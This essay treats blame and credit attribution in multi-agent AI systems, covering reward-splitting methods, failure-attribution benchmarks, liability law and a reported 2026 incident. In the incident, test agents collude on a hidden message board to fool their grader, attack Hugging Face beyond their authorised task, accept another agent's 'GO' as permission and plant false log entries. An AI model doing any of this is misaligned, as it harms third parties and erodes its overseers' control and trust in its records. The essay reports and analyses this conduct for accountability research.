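The problem of dividing credit for a team's result among its members is older than language models. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If a whole team receives one reward, that reward does not show whether any one agent's action helped. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) describes this *credit assignment* problem as central to reinforcement learning with several agents.

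Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed what are now called *difference rewards*. An agent's reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action instead. This is the all-but-one rule with the default action as the baseline. The agents' rewards may not add up to the team's score, but this doesn't harm training, since each agent only needs to learn which of its actions help the team.

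A sensible default action can be hard to find. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published COMA, a method that uses a *counterfactual baseline* instead. It keeps the other agents' actions fixed and compares the result of the agent's action with the average result of all the actions it might have chosen, weighted by how likely it was to choose each. Suppose an agent had a 70% chance of choosing an action worth 10 points to the team and a 30% chance of choosing one worth nothing. The average is 7, so the agent gets a credit of 3 for the useful action and −7 for the useless one. COMA estimates these values with a second program that learns alongside the agents, so it doesn't have to rerun anything.

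Difference rewards and COMA help agents learn, but they were not designed to assign blame for a bad result. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), by Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic, measures how much better the team would have done if some members had acted as well as possible and the others had behaved as they did. It then compares several ways of dividing the lost performance among the agents.

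They found that the Shapley value can increase an agent's blame when the agent improves. Suppose the reviewer in our example starts rewriting the coder's programs instead of checking them. With the original coder, the team's failure rate falls from 80% to 70%. But the reviewer would also spoil the substitute coder's better programs, so the failure rate with that coder rises from 20% to 50%. The reviewer's Shapley share rises from 30 points to 40, even though the actual team fails less often. A developer who trained agents to keep their blame low would therefore discourage this improvement.

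Another rule, the Banzhaf index, can assign more blame than there is to divide. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose a method that avoids both faults but leaves part of the loss unassigned. In 2022 they adapted the Halpern–Pearl definition to long sequences of decisions by agents that each see only part of the situation. They argued that a measure of responsibility should also account for an agent's ability to manipulate its own score.

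### The Who&When benchmark

The coder's share of 40 points describes how the team usually fails, but in any particular run the coder may have written a flawless program that the reviewer then broke. To explain a single run, an investigator has to keep the log unchanged up to a suspected step, correct that step, and ask whether the run would then have succeeded.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents in a dataset called Who&When. People had designed the team by hand in 58 of the runs, and software had assembled it in the other 126. The agents were given questions that required work such as web searches and calculations. Experts read the logs and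 agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps from the logs. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Steps are harder to identify because one agent may take dozens of them, and many later steps repeat an earlier mistake.

Later methods do better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare eleven of them, including their own, EMFA. EMFA works backwards from the wrong answer to find which earlier outputs it relied on, then forwards to see where the error entered. It separately looks for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This produces up to four candidate steps, and a language model judges which of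 them, if corrected, would have rescued the run. The table gives the accuracy of four of the methods:

| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

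In the automatic teams' runs, a model that read the whole log found the right step less often than a random guess would. EMFA found it in half of those runs and a third of the others, so a developer who relied on it would still often fix the wrong step.

The ranking of the best methods is not very secure. The hand-designed team supplied only 58 runs, and EMFA found the step in just two more of them than CHIEF did. EMFA's main results also come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. A newer model would not necessarily do better, though, because EMFA was less accurate with all three newer open-weight models that Liao and colleagues tried.

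A successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs. Its designers replayed successful runs exactly up to some step and inserted an error there, so they know where the error is without relying on an expert's opinion. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that inserting errors can leave clues. In the runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, no reasoning appears after the faulty step. Picking the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, without understanding what went wrong. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves the benchmark's single-agent runs out of its tests because methods already score close to the maximum on them. Clues like this may partly explain those high scores.

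*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces another benchmark and also reports a more lenient score, which accepts any answer within a fixed number of steps of the labelled step. An answer a few steps off can still help a developer, because she can read the surrounding part of the log.

Some failures can't be traced to a step that made success impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied single agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Replaying the runs confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the job. By convention, these runs are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better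 than chance on failures with a confirmed step. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats simple rules like this, not just its accuracy.

### Reading the log or testing the correction

The expert labels in Who&When and EMFA's final check both rely on judgements of the logs, without rerunning the job with the suspected step corrected. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. It cites a catalogue of agent failures in which poor checking of results was also common in successful runs. A failed run with a careless reviewer might therefore have failed even with a careful one.

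Experts who read the same log often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anybody marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked 56%. Some disagreements were about the baseline, meaning the right way to do the job. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames a different step from one who thinks they could have started by writing code.

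In and colleagues conclude that language models scored badly on earlier tests mainly because those tests accepted only one answer. They ran each model three times on every log, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared that ranking with the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed team's runs and 0.79 on the automatic teams' runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. So models and experts tend to suspect the same steps. But the experts hadn't rerun the jobs to test their opinions either, so this agreement is only indirect evidence that those steps caused the failures.

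A rerun provides more direct evidence, but it needs a comparison. Suppose we correct step 12 and the team then succeeds in 14 of 20 reruns. If it also succeeds in 12 of 20 reruns from the same point with step 12 unchanged, the original run was mostly unlucky and the correction made little difference. If it succeeds in only 2 of 20 with step 12 unchanged, that step mattered a great deal.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by comparing reruns that include a changed action with reruns that keep the original one as a control. It points out that a change can make a run succeed without correcting the earliest cause of the failure. For example, a reviewer might repair a bug that the coder introduced, and a diagnosis that blames the reviewer would still get credit.

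### When two errors were both needed

Suppose the coder introduces a bug at step 3 and the reviewer approves the program at step 7. The run would have succeeded if either the coder had written the line correctly or the reviewer had noticed the bug, so both steps meet the definition of a decisive error. The rule that the earliest decisive error counts always selects the coder's step in such cases, because a reviewer can only miss a bug that already exists. This gives a unique answer, but the order in which the agents acted doesn't show who contributed more.

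When several corrections would have worked, Liao and colleagues use further rules, for example to choose between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. These rules depend on what each agent's role required, so they are closer to judging blame than to measuring causal contribution. A benchmark could instead accept more than one answer, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several.

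If either of two errors was enough to cause the failure, neither counts as decisive under the definition. Suppose two research agents each supply a wrong figure for a sum. Correcting only one figure still leaves the total wrong. The but-for test had the same problem when each of the three factories discharged 40 units into the lake. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines a decisive step only for runs in which a single correction would have prevented the failure. A benchmark that requires one decisive error per run has to exclude the other runs or mislabel them.

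*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing every minimal set of corrections that would have made the run succeed. For the missed bug, the list has two entries, one for the coder's step and one for the reviewer's. For the sum, it has a single entry containing both figures. The Shapley shares would be equal in both cases, as they were for the two shooters, so they don't show whether one correction is enough or both are needed.

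Their method first reruns the job with each single correction, then with pairs. It uses a map of which messages influenced which others to skip pairs that cannot matter. In 90 simulated cases, it produced the right list every time with an average of 25 reruns, compared with 56 for trying every step and every pair. It also succeeded in all 24 cases with four agents that ran on a small language model. In the cases that needed two corrections, neither testing one correction at a time nor having a language model read the log ever produced the right list.

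These cases were easier than real ones because Li and colleagues had corrupted the messages themselves, so they had the correct version of each message to put back. Their method also does not look for pairs in which one error influenced the other, such as a coder misreading the job and a reviewer making a further mistake because of it. When they hid a tenth of the links in the map of the simulated runs, the share of correct lists fell from 100% to 55%. Checking longer runs also takes many more reruns. For a log of 100 steps, trying each correction alone and every pair takes 5,050 reruns, or 15,150 if each is repeated three times to allow for chance.

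## Who answers for what a group of AI agents does

An AI agent owns nothing and cannot pay damages, so even when an investigator knows which agent caused a failure, courts look to the people and companies involved with it. The *developer* trained the model, the *deployer* put the agent in a product, the *user* gave it a task, and the *owner of the environment* runs the website or computer where it acted.

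Suppose a customer asks a travel company's AI agent to book a flight, and it buys 40 non-refundable tickets. The developer may be at fault if the model often ignores spending limits, and the travel company if it gave the agent a payment card with no limit. The customer may be at fault if she told it to buy every cheap ticket it could find, and the airline if hidden text on its website misled the agent. The same 40 purchases could appear in the log in all four cases, so we can't determine who is responsible from the log alone, just as we can't from a record that a tonne of carbon dioxide was emitted.

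### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody answers for what a machine does. His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
3. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible.

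One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns its own schedule and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs him business. He thought we would have to either give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*. Most of today's language models do not keep learning while people use them, but training still gives them behaviour that nobody wrote.

The usual reply is that the first step requires too much foresight. A zookeeper cannot predict when or whom a tiger will attack, but she knows that it might attack, and she controls the cage. If she leaves the cage open, she is responsible for the injuries. In the same way, a company that cannot predict what its agents will do has a reason to contain them.

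The reply works less well if the keeper locked the cage properly but the lock had a hidden flaw. She is then not to blame, though the law can still make her pay for the harm, as it does with owners of dangerous animals in many countries. Victims can then be compensated, but there is still no one to blame.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

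### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. Some found a way to leave messages for one another and began looking for ways to fool the program they thought would mark their work.

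METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what happened next. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack was pointless even for cheating, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers and OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to defeat.

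The many parties that contributed to the break-in include the agents, OpenAI, the designers of the impossible tasks, the users who left passwords exposed online, and the companies whose software had flaws, including Hugging Face itself. But OpenAI developed the models, deployed them, set their tasks and ran the test environment, so there is little to dispute about which of those four roles should carry the responsibility.

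OpenAI's reports support the reply to Matthias, although *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' behaviour "dangerous actions that no human directed", which sounds like a responsibility gap. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

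The company had also left off safeguards it uses in its products. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

OpenAI's staff illustrate the problem of many hands. One team saw the message board in May, and other employees decided not to stop the June run. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Perhaps no individual knew enough to foresee the attack, but the company as a whole had most of the information needed to do so.

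OpenAI now faces several lawsuits. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued it under California's computer crime law. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports the nonprofit's argument that developers cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. The claim requires that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and the ban on blaming the AI does not obviously settle whether the company did. A court may have to decide whether something an agent wrote in its reasoning counts as the company's knowledge.

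California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That may be a fair complaint about how the state chooses its targets, but it does not reduce what OpenAI contributed to this attack. No court has yet tested the claims.

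### Could the agents be to blame?

Blame normally requires control, knowledge and an acceptable alternative. The agents chose their actions, and METR found that many of them recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They also had an acceptable alternative, since refusing would have lost them at most a test score, and a few did refuse. List and Pettit's conditions for blaming a company seem to fit these agents fairly well.

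Several philosophers would still object. In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had proposed a middle position in 2004, that a program could be the source of a moral wrong, which justifies correcting or removing it, without being responsible in the way a person is. OpenAI's decision to withdraw its research model fits this middle position.

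The agents' written reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's text may not reveal what drove its behaviour. OpenAI describes an exchange in which one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. We could read this as a sign of a weak conscience, or as a sign that the agent never understood who had the right to authorise anything.

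Even if the agents were to blame, OpenAI would be no less to blame. A company and its employees can both be responsible for the same act, and so could a company and its AI agents.

### Runs, models or companies

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Each agent was a separate *run*, with its own task and memory. We could therefore count about 700 contributors, two, or one.

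Removing a single run would probably have changed little. The agent that started the main message board later passed its notes to an "exact duplicate", a run of the same task with a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Other agents had started a different board five hours before the main one. But removing the internal model would have removed the main force behind the attack, and without OpenAI's test there would have been no attack.

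Shares of responsibility also depend on what we count as one agent. Suppose 20 runs take part in an attack, some using model X and some using model Y. The table gives each model's Shapley share if we treat each run as an agent and add up the shares of that model's runs, and if we treat each model as a single agent.

| Runs | Runs needed for the attack | Counting runs | Counting models |
|---|---|---|---|
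| 19 of X, 1 of Y | 10 | X 95%, Y 5% | X 100%, Y 0 |
| 12 of X, 8 of Y | 15 | X 60%, Y 40% | X 50%, Y 50% |

If one company made and ran both models, its share is 100% in every cell.

Runs of one model are also less independent than people. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. We would call this about 480 separate decisions if the agents were people, but with runs of the same model it is more accurate to call it one tendency that appeared hundreds of times. If a model refuses to join an attack in one run out of ten, the refusing run hardly deserves separate praise. The refusal rate is what matters, and the developer can measure it and try to raise it.

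The runs did differ in their tasks and in the messages they read, so counting runs still helps us reconstruct events and find the coordinators. Counting models helps us explain why so many agents behaved alike and decide which model to retrain or withdraw. We have to count companies for compensation, because only they can pay.

Whether a court counts the attack as a whole or each agent separately could also affect a penalty. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Each defendant would owe $2,500 if the court treated the attack as one violation, or $1.75 million if it treated each of the 700 agents as a violation.

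### Prices nobody agreed on

Sellers increasingly let software set their prices, and customers may pay more as a result, even though no seller planned it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. In each round, each program received the previous prices and chose one of 15 possible prices, learning by trial and error which choices earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

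Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers act as a single monopoly. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. If competitive sellers would earn £100 and a monopoly £200, the programs earned £170 to £190. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually raised them again. This looks like the punishment that keeps a human cartel together.

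Other economists have since found high prices in similar simulations, but they disagree about the cause. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that such programs may explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. The original programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take too long for most shops. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents built on language models reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went.

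Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, and only after about a year. The stations did not disclose what software they used, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing behaviour.

Suppose a litre can of paint would cost €10 under competition but costs €12 when two shops both use such software, so each customer loses €2 per can. If the price would return to €10 when either shop stopped, all-but-one assigns €2 to each shop, and the Shapley value assigns €1 to each. Both figures depend on the competitive price, which nobody observed. When such losses are spread over many sellers and millions of purchases, they resemble climate damage more than a break-in.

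This case may leave a gap in liability. Competition law in Europe and the United States mainly prohibits agreements, and there is no obvious agreement when programs separately learn to keep prices high. The shops can still be responsible if they keep using software that they have reason to think overcharges customers. A case is easier to bring when competitors share a software supplier. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over software that used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, and the two sides proposed a settlement in 2025.

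### How the two cases differ from climate change

| | Climate change | Hugging Face incident | Pricing algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated choices | Partly, through shared prices, laws and technology | Strongly, through a shared model and shared messages | Partly, through similar software and rivals' prices |
| Intention | Most emitters want energy or profit, not warming | Agents pursued a test score and often knew they were exceeding their task | Sellers want profit and need not intend to cooperate |
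| Traceability | Good for large emitters, poor for particular losses | Good once OpenAI opened its records | Sellers are known, but often not their software or the competitive price |
| Speed | Decades | Days | Perhaps a year |
| Ability to stop | No single party | One company | Each seller can stop its own software |

Agents that share a model are more dangerous as a group, because a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. They are also easier to correct, because a developer can change them all by withdrawing or retraining that model. No single party has similar control over the motorists whose emissions contribute to climate change.

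Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Both remarks are about intent and don't address whether OpenAI was careless, which most of the blame depends on.

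The greatest difference is that OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, whereas a government that closes its coal plants still suffers from everyone else's emissions. OpenAI therefore had a much clearer forward-looking responsibility than any emitter. It began stopping the active runs on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The agents' speed also made that responsibility more demanding. They went from running their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling parts of several server clusters in under 13 hours, so a person who reviews logs once a day could miss the whole attack.

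### Identifiers and records

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that AI agents were responsible for the breach, but did not know which model powered them. The link to OpenAI emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords and found that both companies were investigating the same ones.

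Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). Each agent would carry an *identifier* that lets websites recognize it as an AI agent and can link it to whoever is accountable for it. Companies would also keep *activity logs* of what their agents did. In related work, Chan and colleagues suggested identifying each running copy of a system separately, so that an investigator could distinguish runs of the same model.

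Each step of attribution needs something different from such records:

| Step | What the records would need to contain |
|---|---|
| Testing for causation | Every message and action, and saved states from which to rerun |
| Dividing the harm | A separate identifier for each run, with its model version and task |
| Deciding whose act counts | The developer, deployer and user, and who could give the agent instructions |
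| Tracing the effects | Times and identifiers that match the victim's own logs |
| Adding up small contributions | Comparable records from many companies |
| Judging blame | Earlier warnings, the safeguards in use, and who could have stopped the run |

METR's investigation shows how useful good records can be. METR searched for the runs that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But it could not test what would have happened without a particular agent, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and METR says it cannot rule out that Sol misled it.

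Agents had inserted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently all as small tests. A log is therefore more trustworthy if the agents cannot write to it, though detailed logs expose users' private conversations. Identifiers are also unreliable, because an agent that is trying to escape detection, or is run by a criminal, will not carry an honest one. Websites could refuse agents that have no identifier, but this would not stop an agent that breaks in.

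Near the end of the incident, the agents ran into the identification problem too. One admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name, and some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published a key, and they sent 429 signed messages. Valid signatures could show that the same key had signed two messages, but not which company had launched the agent that held the key.

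Investigators cannot tell from records of the attack alone why the model behaved as it did. According to The Decoder, METR has also called for them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. Nobody could have connected the attack to that run without training records.

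### When several companies are liable in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because its product learned to behave unexpectedly. This resolves much of Matthias's worry about compensation.

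If several businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. For example, if an app's agent deletes a family's only copies of their photographs, and both the app and the AI model inside it were defective, the family can require either company to pay the full cost of recovering the photographs. Neither company would owe the family less if an outsider, such as a hacker, had contributed to the damage.

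The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. Companies that keep good activity logs will find it easier to rebut such a presumption.

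Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to personal property and the destruction of private data. Hugging Face could not use it, because it is a company and the main model was never on the market. A customer who paid €2 too much for paint could not use it either. A business that only uses an AI agent is usually not liable under the directive, unless it has substantially modified the product or sells it under its own name.

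A company that has compensated the family can try to recover part of the money from the others. The directive leaves it to national law how to divide the cost among them, so a court may still have to choose whether to divide it equally, by fault or by causal contribution.
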